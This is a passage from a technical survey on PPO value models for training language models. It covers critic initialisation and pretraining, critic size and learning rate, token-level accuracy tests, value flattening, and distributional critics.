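In the usual preference setup, the value model starts as a copy of the reward model. Both read text and output one number, so the copy needs no new layers. The main alternative is to copy the supervised fine-tuned model and replace its output layer with a value head, a new layer that turns the model's representation of the text into a single number. The copied layers are already good at modelling language, but the head starts untrained.

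The policy and the value model can also share one network with two output layers. This saves the memory of a whole model, but every gradient step on the value loss changes the policy too. The experiments in this section all used a separate value model, so they do not test sharing.

Whatever the value model's starting weights, engineers can also train it before PPO begins, a step called value pretraining. They freeze the policy, sample responses from it, and train the value model to predict the returns until its predictions are reasonably good.

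### Starting points in chat training

Zheng and colleagues compared these options on their chat model with preference rewards. They used PPO-max, so the KL penalty and reward clipping were on throughout. They initialised one critic from the reward model and another from the supervised model with a random value head. They also tried training the critic alone until its loss was close to zero before starting PPO.

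Runs that initialised the critic from the reward model differed early in training from those that used the supervised model, but both converged to similar results. Pretraining the critic made early training steadier. Zheng and colleagues think that without pretraining, the first updates mostly fit the critic and give the policy no consistent direction. They recommend pretraining instead of the usual warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first steps. PPO-max initialises the critic from the reward model and then pretrains it.

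### How a reward-model start can shorten responses

Initialising the value model from the reward model worked much worse in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025). The ByteDance team trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with $\lambda = 0.95$, no KL penalty, and a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. As soon as training started, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

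The automatic check uses only the final answer, so there was no obvious reason why it would favour short responses. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and found that they were more positive for tokens earlier in the response.

They trace this to how reward models learn. Training uses only the score at the end of a response, and the model tends to score a response lower the less complete it is. A value model initialised from it therefore predicts too low a return at the start and raises its prediction as the response goes on. Each rise produces a positive TD error, even if the new token did not improve the chance of a correct answer. GAE sums these errors from each token onward, so an early token's advantage includes more of them than a late token's. The reward models in Huang and colleagues' summarisation study also gave very low outputs before the end of a response, although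 those outputs did not rise steadily.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000-token responses and gets half of them right. With rewards of 1 and −1, the average return is 0. The copied value model predicts −1 at the first token and climbs steadily to 0 at the last, so each TD error during the climb is 0.001. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the weights in GAE add up to about 20, which gives most tokens an advantage of about 0.02 from the climb alone. The final reward barely affects the advantages of tokens more than 100 places from the end, so roughly the first 900 tokens get an advantage close to 0.02 whether the answer is right or wrong.

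In this example the bias is the same for nearly all tokens, because GAE effectively looks only a few dozen tokens ahead. Yuan and colleagues measured the largest bias at the earliest tokens, which requires the predictions to climb fastest at the beginning.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to favour early tokens and so writes less. One place this could happen is the token that ends the response. Suppose a response stops at token 500, where the value model still predicts −0.5. The end token's advantage is 1.5 if the answer is right and −0.5 if it is wrong, which averages 0.5 if half of such responses are right. Continuing has an advantage of about 0.02. Until training corrects the value model's predictions, PPO will favour stopping early.

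### Value pretraining in VC-PPO

Yuan and colleagues call their remedy value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). They keep the policy frozen, continuously sample responses from it, and train the value model on the full observed returns ($\lambda = 1$). They track the value loss and the explained variance, which is the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect value model and 0 for one that always predicts the same number. Once training converges, they save the value model and reuse it in every later experiment with the same starting policy.

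The value loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the model learning the right range of values and the slow phase as it learning which tokens help. Response length no longer collapsed when PPO started from the pretrained value model.

VC-PPO also uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy and the critic. With both changes, Yuan and colleagues report that the AIME score rose from 5.6% to 49.0%. However, the lower figure comes from runs with an 8,000-token context and the higher one from a run with 16,000. They ran their ablations at 8,000 tokens, where the improvement was from 5.6% to 41.9%:

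| Test | PPO | VC-PPO without separate $\lambda$ values | VC-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt (%) | 5.6 | 29.4 | 41.9 |
| AIME, solved within 32 attempts (%) | 36.7 | 66.7 | 76.6 |
| GPQA, science questions (%) | 38.7 | 46.9 | 48.6 |
| Codeforces, programming (%) | 7.3 | 9.9 | 11.4 |

The rise from 5.6% to 29.4% may not be due to pretraining alone. The AIME and GPQA scores in the middle column are identical to those of another run in the paper, which used $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the critic. If the middle run used that setting too, it differs from plain PPO in $\lambda$ as well as in pretraining. The table also has no run that uses separate $\lambda$ values without pretraining. VAPO, a later ByteDance recipe, provides more direct evidence of pretraining's effect, since its AIME score fell from 60 to 11 without value pretraining.

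Yuan and colleagues also varied the length of pretraining and compared the resulting policies after 100 steps of PPO:

| Test | 50 pretraining steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt (%) | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME, solved within 32 attempts (%) | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA (%) | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Codeforces (%) | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

They recommend 100 steps and suspect that the value model overfits after that. All four measures improve between 50 and 100 steps, so stopping at 50 was probably too early. The evidence of overfitting is weaker. Between 100 and 150 steps, only the single-attempt AIME score falls by more than 0.1 points, and its drop of 5 points could be noise because AIME has few problems.

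### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that pretraining the value model helps. However, initialising it from a reward model without correction ruined training in one study and did little harm in the other. Several differences in their settings could explain this. Zheng and colleagues compared initialising from a supervised model with initialising from a reward model only in chat, and Yuan and colleagues did not compare the two.

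| Setting | Zheng and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues, plain PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Responses | Chat answers | Long chains of thought |
| Reward | Preference, normalised and clipped | Verifiable, 1 or −1 |
| KL penalty | Yes | No |
| $\lambda$ for advantages | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Critic's training target | Full return, as the paper defines it | Estimate with $\lambda = 0.95$ |

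Response length probably matters most, because it affects how quickly the critic can correct its errors during PPO. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the critic's target uses its own predictions from about 20 tokens ahead, on average, so each round of fitting extends accurate values about 20 tokens further back from the end. Accurate values would reach the start of a 300-token answer after about 15 rounds, but a 6,000-token chain of thought would need about 300. Learning should be faster in practice, because a correction at one position also changes predictions at others. If the target is the full return, as in Zheng and colleagues' definition, every position gets an unbiased target from the first round.

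The KL penalty may also have protected the chat model by keeping the policy close to its starting point while the critic improved. Yuan and colleagues trained their policy without this penalty. Once the policy stopped writing long chains of thought, it no longer produced examples from which the critic could learn that long responses succeed.

The kind of reward is a less likely cause, because the copied critic scores unfinished text too low whichever reward PPO uses. But the reward could have hidden the problem in chat, where Zheng and colleagues' reward model sometimes gave longer answers higher scores, which would counteract the critic's bias towards stopping.

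Mathematics training can work without value pretraining if the critic does not start from a reward model. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with a critic of only 0.6 billion parameters. The critic started from a pretrained language model with a new value head and had no warm-up. The policy still improved on its starting point, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. A new value head predicts poorly, but it has not learned to give unfinished text low scores. This suggests that starting the critic from a reward model did more harm in Yuan and colleagues' runs than skipping value pretraining. A direct test would keep the reward-model start and vary only response length.

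### Which responses to pretrain on

Yuan and colleagues pretrain the critic on responses from the policy that PPO is about to train. This matches the critic to the policy it will first evaluate, but few of that policy's long responses may be correct. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that only 5.0% of responses above 24,000 tokens from the initial policy of a 35-billion-parameter reasoning model were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 steps of reinforcement learning. A critic trained only on the initial policy's responses could learn that very long responses nearly always fail, which stops being true as the policy improves.

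They therefore pretrained one critic on responses from policies of different strengths and another on responses from the initial policy alone. The rewards were verifiable, and responses could reach about 50,000 tokens. The critic pretrained on mixed data explained more of the variation in returns early in PPO, but the other gradually narrowed the gap. After 1,600 steps, the policy trained with the mixed-data critic averaged 80.78 across seven benchmarks, and the policy trained with the other critic averaged 79.86.

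That difference of 0.92 points is weak evidence for mixing policies, because the mixed dataset was also much larger. It contained 327,680 responses, compared with 65,536 from the initial policy alone, and nearly ten times as many tokens. Shen and colleagues also did not systematically measure how much results vary between random seeds. The mixed data could have made the critic less accurate at first, because a stronger policy is more likely to complete the same unfinished response correctly. In their runs, the benefit of seeing more long successes, or of having more data, outweighed any such error.

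Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also found a large pretraining set essential. They sample only one response per prompt, so they cannot use the average reward of several responses as a baseline and need an accurate critic from the start.

Even a capable model needs to know about the policy whose values it estimates. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, found that GPT-5 estimated values poorly when it did not know enough about the policy that would finish the response. The same partial response to a hard problem may have a high value for one policy and a low value for another. Their own critic writes out its reasoning before estimating a value. They first train it to imitate written reasoning, then use reinforcement learning to match its predictions to actual returns, and only then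 start updating the policy.

### The new value head

Starting from a language model avoids the reward model's bias but introduces a problem with gradients. The value head computes its prediction as $v = w^\top h$, where $h$ is the model's internal representation and $w$ holds the head's weights. If the prediction differs from the return by $e$, the gradients of the loss $\tfrac12 e^2$ are

$$\nabla_w = e\,h, \qquad \nabla_h = e\,w.$$

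The representation $h$ is large compared with the initial weights $w$, so the head receives a much larger gradient than the layers below it. The head of Shen and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter critic had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates. Training programs often cap the norm of the whole gradient at 1, so a large gradient in the head also shrinks the updates for every other layer.

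Shen and colleagues raised this cap to 10 and drew the head's initial weights with a standard deviation of $1/(H+1)$, where $H$ is the length of $h$, or about 0.0005 for this model. With this smaller standard deviation, the value loss averaged 0.45 over the first 20 pretraining steps, compared with 0.72 for a standard deviation of 0.01, because the initial predictions were closer to zero. By the last 20 steps the losses were 0.21 and 0.24, so most of the benefit had gone.

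Changing the cap had no visible effect on the loss, which ended at 0.20 with a cap of 1, a cap of 10 and no cap. The cap of 1 rescaled 99.7% of updates, and the cap of 10 rescaled 12.5%. This result would be expected if the optimiser was Adam, which divides out most of any steady change in gradient size. Shen and colleagues measured both changes only by the value loss during pretraining, so the changes may make no difference to the finished policy.

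Hou and colleagues also saw much larger gradients in the critic than in the policy, so they froze the critic's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and trained only the remaining layers. Shen and colleagues adopted this approach for pretraining.

### How large the critic needs to be

To avoid training a full-sized value model, Liu and colleagues tested smaller ones from the Qwen3 family on mathematics with verifiable rewards. A 0.6-billion-parameter value model improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, but less than a full-sized one did. A 1.7-billion-parameter value model also worked for the 8-billion-parameter policy but could not reliably train a 14-billion-parameter policy. A 4-billion-parameter value model could, which suggests that the minimum size grows with the size of the policy.

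They then tried averaging the predictions of two small critics. Two critics that started from the same language model and saw the same data made nearly identical predictions, even with different value heads, so the second added little. Liu and colleagues made the critics differ by splitting each prompt's responses between them. With this change, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could train the 14-billion-parameter policy, and peak memory was about 20% lower than with a full-sized critic. Their method also ignored the advantages of some tokens and changed the entropy bonus, a term that rewards varied output, so the results may not be due to the second critic alone.

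A small critic may do better than a large one if it has more information. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduce πPPO, which gives the critic other responses to the same prompt, labelled as correct or incorrect, while the policy gets only the prompt and its own text. They trained Qwen3 policies on mathematics with rewards of 0 or 1, and pretrained every critic for 50 steps.

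| Policy | Method | Critic | Explained variance | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | PPO | 4 billion | 0.446 | 43.5 |
| 4 billion | πPPO | 4 billion | 0.692 | 50.3 |
| 4 billion | πPPO | 0.6 billion | 0.655 | 47.8 |
| 8 billion | PPO | 8 billion | 0.564 | 47.9 |
| 8 billion | πPPO | 8 billion | 0.659 | 51.6 |
| 8 billion | πPPO | 1.7 billion | 0.632 | 49.9 |

For both policies, a small critic with the extra responses beat a full-sized critic without them. Shrinking the critic still lowered the two policies' accuracy by 2.5 and 1.7 points, even though explained variance fell only slightly. Explained variance fell more when Liang and colleagues shrank ordinary PPO critics, so a small critic may not work as well without the extra information.

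There is less evidence for very small and very large models. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) avoids PPO for tiny models on the grounds that an equally tiny critic is too inaccurate. Shen and colleagues pretrained critics of 35 and 397 billion parameters and found that the larger one had a lower, steadier loss. But the larger critic also trained on more responses (1.85 million versus 1.13 million), and they did not pair both critics with the same policy.

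### The critic's learning rate

Engineers usually give the critic a higher learning rate than the policy, because the returns the critic predicts change whenever the policy does. Yuan and colleagues set the critic's rate at twice the policy's, Zheng and colleagues at 3.3 times and Shen and colleagues at five times. Shen and colleagues also train the critic on each batch twice and the policy once, which lets the critic adapt even faster.

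The drawback of a faster critic is that it reacts more strongly to noisy targets. A response that had an 80% chance of success still gives a target of either 1 or −1. The best ratio should therefore depend on batch size and on how quickly the policy changes. Yuan and colleagues and Shen and colleagues did not compare ratios with everything else fixed, so their settings show that ratios of two and five can work, but not which is better. Hou and colleagues also update the policy and critic at different frequencies, because they consider the dependence of each on the other the main source of instability when training with one response per prompt.

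## How accurate value models are at the token level

A value model's training loss compares each prediction with the noisy outcome of a single response, so it doesn't show whether the predictions are right at each token. Even a perfect prediction of 0.7 is off by 0.3 when the outcome is 1 and by 0.7 when it is 0.

Researchers can measure the true value more directly, by giving the policy an unfinished response and sampling as many continuations as they like. The average reward of the continuations is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value. If the true chance of success is $p$, the standard error with $K$ continuations is

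$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.11 for 20 continuations, 0.044 for 128 and 0.031 for 256.

Comparing a critic's predictions with Monte Carlo values can answer three different questions about the critic. These questions need separate tests, as illustrated by a critic that predicts one constant per problem, equal to the policy's success rate on that problem.

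| Question | Test | Result for one constant per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Are the predictions close to the true values on average? | Mean absolute error, or explained variance | Can be good |
| Do they rank possible next steps correctly? | Sample several next steps and check whether the best one gets the highest prediction | Chance |
| Do they fall where a solution goes wrong? | Compare the change in prediction across a step with the change in Monte Carlo value | No change to compare |

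Suppose the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and that the value at each step of a response is 0.1 above or below the problem's average. The variance of the values is then 0.16 between problems and 0.01 within them. A critic that predicts the problem's average at every step would explain 94% of the total variance (0.16 out of 0.17), even though it can't distinguish one step of a response from another.

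If the same calculation uses the observed returns, which have a variance of 0.25, the constant critic explains 64% of the variance and a perfect critic explains only 68%, so explained variance is a weak test of token-level accuracy. Figures measured against returns, such as Liang and colleagues' 0.446 for an ordinary PPO critic, are also not comparable with figures measured against Monte Carlo values.

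### VinePPO

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, introduced this test for language-model critics in work they first released in 2024. They also used Monte Carlo values for training. VinePPO has no value model. It splits each response into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation, and samples nine continuations from the start of each step. The advantage of a step is the change in average reward across it,

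$$\hat{A} = \hat{V}_{\text{MC}}(\text{after the step}) - \hat{V}_{\text{MC}}(\text{before the step}),$$

and every token in the step gets this advantage. The extra continuations serve only to estimate values, so the policy does not train on them.

In one of their examples, the task is to find $g(4)$ given $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$. The policy should find the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, but it wrote that it needed $f(4)$. That step had an advantage of −0.6, and the later steps, which carried the mistake through to a wrong answer, had advantages of 0.

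Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO on two mathematics datasets, MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (grade-school problems). They used RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, which they first fine-tuned on each dataset's worked solutions. Rewards were 0 or 1, responses had at most 1,024 tokens, and the KL coefficient was 0.0001. They tuned PPO's settings extensively on the smaller model and used the same settings for VinePPO.

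VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH, where PPO took DeepSeekMath to 42.8%. Each training step took longer, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy:

| On MATH | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per PPO step | 80 s | 312 s |
| Average time per VinePPO step | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in steps to match PPO's best accuracy | 9× | 2.8× |
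| Reduction in time to match it | 3.0× | 1.51× |

The average step times are consistent with the time saving for DeepSeekMath, but for RhoMath they imply a saving of only about 1.9×. The 3.0× saving may therefore depend on which part of training the comparison covers. Sampling one or three continuations instead of nine made each RhoMath training step faster but lowered accuracy and slowed overall progress.

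Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute all of VinePPO's gain over PPO to better value estimates, but the two methods also compute the advantage differently. PPO worked best with $\lambda = 1$ in their search, so its advantage was the outcome of a single response minus the predicted value. If a step leaves the probability of success unchanged at $p$, the variance of that advantage is $p(1-p)$ even with a perfect critic. VinePPO subtracts one average of nine outcomes from another, so its variance is $2p(1-p)/9$, which is 4.5 times lower. Some of the gain may therefore come from a reduction in noise that no critic could provide at $\lambda = 1$. However, with a critic that valued steps accurately, PPO could use a smaller $\lambda$ to get the same reduction without extra sampling.

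VinePPO needs much more compute as chains of thought get longer. If each step is 50 tokens long, a 1,000-token response has 20 steps, and generating nine continuations from each step, at an average of 500 tokens per continuation, adds 90,000 tokens. An 8,000-token response would add about 5.8 million, because it has eight times as many steps and each continuation is eight times as long.

### What VinePPO's tests found about the critic

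Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the critic from their PPO runs with Monte Carlo estimates, each averaged over 256 continuations. The critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally indicate a well-trained critic. But the critic often gave high values to steps from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to steps from which the policy almost always succeeded.

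The VinePPO paper counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the Monte Carlo value. On MATH with DeepSeekMath, the critic's accuracy rose gradually to 65% during training, while VinePPO's nine-sample estimates were correct 70–90% of the time. These percentages depend heavily on easy cases, where the outcome is almost settled. An average of nine outcomes can only be a multiple of one ninth, and if the true value is between 0.3 and 0.7, the average falls within 0.05 of it at most about 27% of the time. VinePPO could only have scored above 70% if most steps had values near 0 or 1, so many of the critic's correct predictions were probably easy cases too.

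To test ranking, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic predicted the highest value for the best one. The critic stayed close to the 20% accuracy expected from guessing for most of training and improved slightly later. VinePPO's nine-sample estimates identified the best step with high accuracy from the same candidates, so there were detectable differences between the steps. Near-ties might still explain part of the critic's poor result, since the researchers also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success.

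The critic's errors grew towards the end of a response, even though the outcome is usually easier to predict there, while VinePPO's errors shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had memorised typical openings but could not generalise to later steps, which vary more. Their experiments with sampling temperature, which controls how much responses vary, are consistent with this. VinePPO learned faster at higher temperatures, while PPO did not benefit and diverged at a temperature of 1.0.

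### Critics compared with group averages

A critic is worth training as a token-level estimator only if it is more accurate than the average reward of several responses to the same problem. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this comparison in *Hista and Numca*. They sampled responses from a fixed policy, cut them off at random points, and estimated the value of each partial response from 20 continuations. They kept only problems that the policy solved 10–80% of the time.

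They first trained a critic for Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it on about 5,000 unfinished responses to 1,000 mathematics problems. The group average came from 40 responses per problem and was the same at every point in a response.

| Estimate | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Group average | 0.164 |
| Critic on unseen data, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.169 |
| Critic on unseen data, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.161 |
| Critic on its own training data, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.158 |
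| Critic on its own training data, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.152 |

On unseen data, the critic did about as well as the group average. It did slightly better on its training data, but that data included how the responses ended. Most of its predictions were very close to the group average, and Chen and colleagues conclude that PPO critics collapse to this baseline.

The errors in the table include noise in the reference values. With 20 continuations, a perfect critic would still have an error of up to about 0.09. The difference between 0.164 and 0.161 is too small to show which estimate is better.

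Matching the group average is still a useful result for a critic. The unseen data represents PPO's first pass over a dataset, when the problems are new. The group average needs 40 attempts at each problem, while the critic reaches the same accuracy from one unfinished attempt. However, the critic does not exceed that accuracy as the attempt continues.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter policy and added science, general knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Here they tested the critic only on its own training data. It beat the group average on all five question sets, by 0.013 to 0.021. It was also more accurate than a single sampled continuation on every set, but less accurate than the average of two. Sampling two continuations from every point would take far more compute than a forward pass of the critic, so the critic's modest accuracy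 is still useful.

*Bringing Value Models Back* reports a more favourable result for critics. When trained to convergence on a fixed value function, critics approximated it better than the average reward of eight responses did. Both results can be right, because an average of eight is noisier than an average of 40, and PPO rarely trains a critic to convergence before the policy changes.

### Whether predictions move in the right direction

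Mean error combines the difficulty of a problem with the progress of a response. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, isolated progress by checking only whether the critic's prediction and the Monte Carlo value moved in the same direction. This matters for PPO because, with $\lambda = 1$ and one final reward, the difference between two tokens' advantages comes entirely from the predicted values:

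$$\hat{A}_t - \hat{A}_{t+1} = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the prediction rises across a mistake, PPO gives the mistake a higher advantage than the token after it.

One sampled response correctly reached $\sin^2 x = 0$ but then gave $x = 0$ as the only solution, although every multiple of $\pi$ is a solution. The policy's chance of finishing correctly fell by 0.992 with this error, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

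For the systematic test, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO on mathematics, with rewards of 0 or 1, responses of up to 8,192 tokens, $\lambda = 1$ and no KL penalty. They tested the critic after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 updates:

- They used the same 64 training problems each time and sampled eight responses to each from the current policy.
- They cut every response at nine positions, from 10% to 90% of its length.
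- They sampled 128 continuations from each position and averaged the rewards.
- For each pair of neighbouring positions, they compared the sign of the change in the average with the sign of the change in the critic's prediction.

Between neighbouring positions, the critic's value and the Monte Carlo value changed in the same direction 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the critic was not tracking progress, but weaker evidence that it had become worse than guessing. Each checkpoint had 4,096 pairs of positions, but the Monte Carlo value did not change in many of them, which left about 2,000 usable pairs at the last checkpoint. That sample size alone gives a margin of error of about two points, and the true margin is wider because the pairs come from only 64 problems. The policy also changed between checkpoints,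 so the later tests used different responses.

Noise in the Monte Carlo values pulls any critic's score towards 50%, so Wang and colleagues also computed the score using only changes larger than one standard error. In a separate experiment, they held the policy fixed while training the critic. The standard critic scored 50.5% on all nonzero changes and 51.2% on the larger ones, so neither noise nor a moving policy seems to explain the low scores. Their redesigned critic scored 52.7% and 53.9% in the same experiment, which is still far from reliable.

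The test counts trivial changes as heavily as important ones. If one position has 0 successes in 128 and the next has 2, the pair passes even the stricter filter and counts as much as the drop of 0.992. A critic that detected large mistakes and guessed everywhere else could still score close to 50%.

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, also with rewards of 0 or 1 and $\lambda = 1$. Monte Carlo values often changed sharply between neighbouring positions, but the critic's predictions hardly changed, however large the true change was. During training the critic got better at separating correct responses from incorrect ones, while its predictions varied less within each response. They call this value flattening. The paper shares several authors with Wang and colleagues', so the two are not fully independent.

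They blame part of the flattening on the loss. With $\lambda = 1$, every position in a response has the same target $R$, so the average loss over the response splits into two terms:

$$\text{average loss} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v)$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average prediction and $\operatorname{Var}(v)$ is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss appears to penalise variation.

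Flat predictions are not optimal, even though the identity is correct. Suppose a problem has a 50% success rate and one step halfway through the response decides the outcome. For a correct response, accurate predictions of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 have a loss of 0.125, half of which comes from the variance term. Flat predictions of 0.5 have no variance term but a loss of 0.25. Wang and colleagues show more generally that, with unlimited data, the true values minimise this loss.

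The cause is more likely how the critic learns from limited data. Almost every long unfinished response occurs only once in training, so the critic is trained on only one outcome for it. Li and colleagues found that neighbouring positions had very similar internal representations and gradients, so training on one position moves the predictions at its neighbours in the same direction. They also trained critics on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid with holes in it, and the predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew. But the amount of training stayed the same, so the larger grids also had less training per square.

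### How an inaccurate critic can still help

A critic that only estimates a problem's difficulty can still reduce noise in PPO. Suppose again that the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Subtracting the overall average of 0.5 from each return leaves a variance of 0.25. Subtracting each problem's own success rate, 0.9 or 0.1, leaves 0.09. Subtracting the problem's success rate also keeps PPO from strongly reinforcing every token of a correct solution to an easy problem.

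Errors in this baseline add noise but no bias, because the prediction does not depend on the next token. Liang and colleagues give the standard proof:

$$\sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, V(s) \;=\; V(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; 0$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, however wrong $V(s)$ is.

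The protection is complete only at $\lambda = 1$. With a smaller $\lambda$, the advantage also contains predictions made after the token, which depend on that token. The following four-step response has a mistake in its third step and a final reward of 0. The policy had an 80% chance of success before the mistake, and the flat critic predicts 0.8 at every step.

| Step | True value before it | Exact critic, $\lambda = 0$ | Exact critic, $\lambda = 1$ | Flat critic, $\lambda = 0$ | Flat critic, $\lambda = 1$ |
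|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 (mistake) | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

With $\lambda = 0$, all the negative advantage falls on the mistake if the critic is exact, and on the last step if it is flat. With $\lambda = 1$, even an exact critic gives the two good steps an advantage of −0.8. This noise averages out over many responses, because the 80% that succeed give the same steps an advantage of 0.2. The flat critic also adds noise at the fourth step, where the outcome no longer depends on what the policy writes. Updates with the flat critic are still right on average, but PPO needs more responses to learn which step was wrong.

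PPO can therefore work with a critic that fails the direction test. In Wang and colleagues' runs, PPO with eight responses per problem raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 23.1% to 37.5%. GRPO, which has no critic, reached 38.5%. PPO still reached 37.4% with one response per problem, which leaves no group to average. These runs do not show how much the critic contributed, because Wang and colleagues did not train without any baseline.

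The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that existing actor-critic methods for language models use the critic only to reduce variance. In some other areas of reinforcement learning, the policy trains directly to maximise the critic's output, so a critic that gets the direction of progress wrong half the time would do much more damage.

### Single tokens and preference rewards

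None of these tests measured the effect of single tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared reasoning steps, and Wang and colleagues tested positions spaced a tenth of a response apart, which can be more than 800 tokens. A critic could predict the overall change across such a stretch and still assign it to the wrong tokens. Testing individual tokens is difficult because most of them change the value very little. When the value is 0.5, estimating the difference between two positions with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 20,000 continuations from each.

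The tests all used policies of at most 8 billion parameters and rewards from automatic checks, so they do not show whether critics trained on preference rewards are equally inaccurate. One wrong step can make a mathematics answer worthless, whereas a reward model may lower a chat response's score only slightly for one bad sentence. If the response's value changes gradually, a critic with smooth predictions would make smaller errors. But the value could also jump when the policy writes a phrase that the reward model scores too highly.

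Measuring a value model's token-level accuracy would take relatively little compute on short preference tasks. Sampling 128 continuations from every token of a 50-token summary takes about 160,000 tokens, compared with several million for nine positions in an 8,000-token chain of thought.

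## Changing what the value model predicts and how it is trained

Ordinary PPO critics learn how hard a problem is but barely track progress through a response. Four papers from 2026 try to improve these critics by changing what the critic outputs, which loss trains it, or what it can use before it predicts. Each paper compares its own method with PPO, and none tests a method from the other three, so these comparisons are not independent replications.

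### Clipping the value loss

The standard critic outputs one number per position and trains on the squared error. Many PPO programs also limit how far a prediction can move during one batch:

$$L_{\text{value}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max\big((V_\phi(s_t) - \hat G_t)^2,\; (V^{\text{clip}}_t - \hat G_t)^2\big)\Big], \qquad V^{\text{clip}}_t = \text{clip}\big(V_\phi(s_t),\, V_{\text{old}}(s_t) - \varepsilon_v,\, V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \varepsilon_v\big)$$

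Here $V_{\text{old}}$ is the value model's prediction when the policy generated the response. As in the policy loss, the gradient disappears only once the prediction has moved far enough in the right direction, in this case more than $\varepsilon_v$ from $V_{\text{old}}$ towards the target. If $V_{\text{old}}$ was 0.5, the target is 1 and $\varepsilon_v = 0.2$, that happens when the prediction rises above 0.7.

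Value clipping limits how much one noisy batch can change the critic's predictions, but it also slows the correction of large errors. At $\varepsilon_v = 0.2$, a critic that predicts 0.1 where the true value is 0.9 needs about four batches to correct the error. The effect of the threshold also depends on the reward's scale. A threshold of 0.2 is a fifth of the range of a 0-or-1 reward, but only a twentieth of a standard deviation if a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 4.

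The evidence against clipping the value loss comes from Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots and may not carry over to language models. Wang and colleagues used a clipped squared error in their PPO baseline for mathematics but did not compare it with an unclipped one.

### Predicting a distribution over bins

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Start Classifying*, turn value prediction into a classification problem. Their method, HL-Gauss PPO, replaces the critic's single output with 101 outputs, one for each of 101 equal bins between −0.1 and 1.1. A softmax function converts the outputs into probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1, and the predicted value is their mean, where $z_i$ is the centre of bin $i$:

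$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{101} p_i(s)\, z_i$$

The training target is also a distribution. Zhou and colleagues centre a narrow normal curve on the return and set each bin's target probability $q_i$ to the area under the curve within that bin. The curve's standard deviation is 0.009, about three-quarters of a bin's width, so a return of 1 puts about 49% of the target in the bin containing 1, 26% in the bin above and 20% in the bin below. The bins extend beyond 0 and 1 because they would otherwise miss half of any curve centred on 0 or 1. The critic minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$, which is lowest when its probabilities match the target. GAE uses only the mean of the critic's distribution, so the rest of PPO stays the same.

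They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with rewards of 0 or 1, responses of up to 3,072 tokens and $\lambda = 1$. Besides HL-Gauss, they tried a classifier with two outcomes, a "one-hot" target that puts all the probability in the nearest bin, and a "two-hot" target that splits it between the two nearest bins. They also ran DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives averages over five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem.

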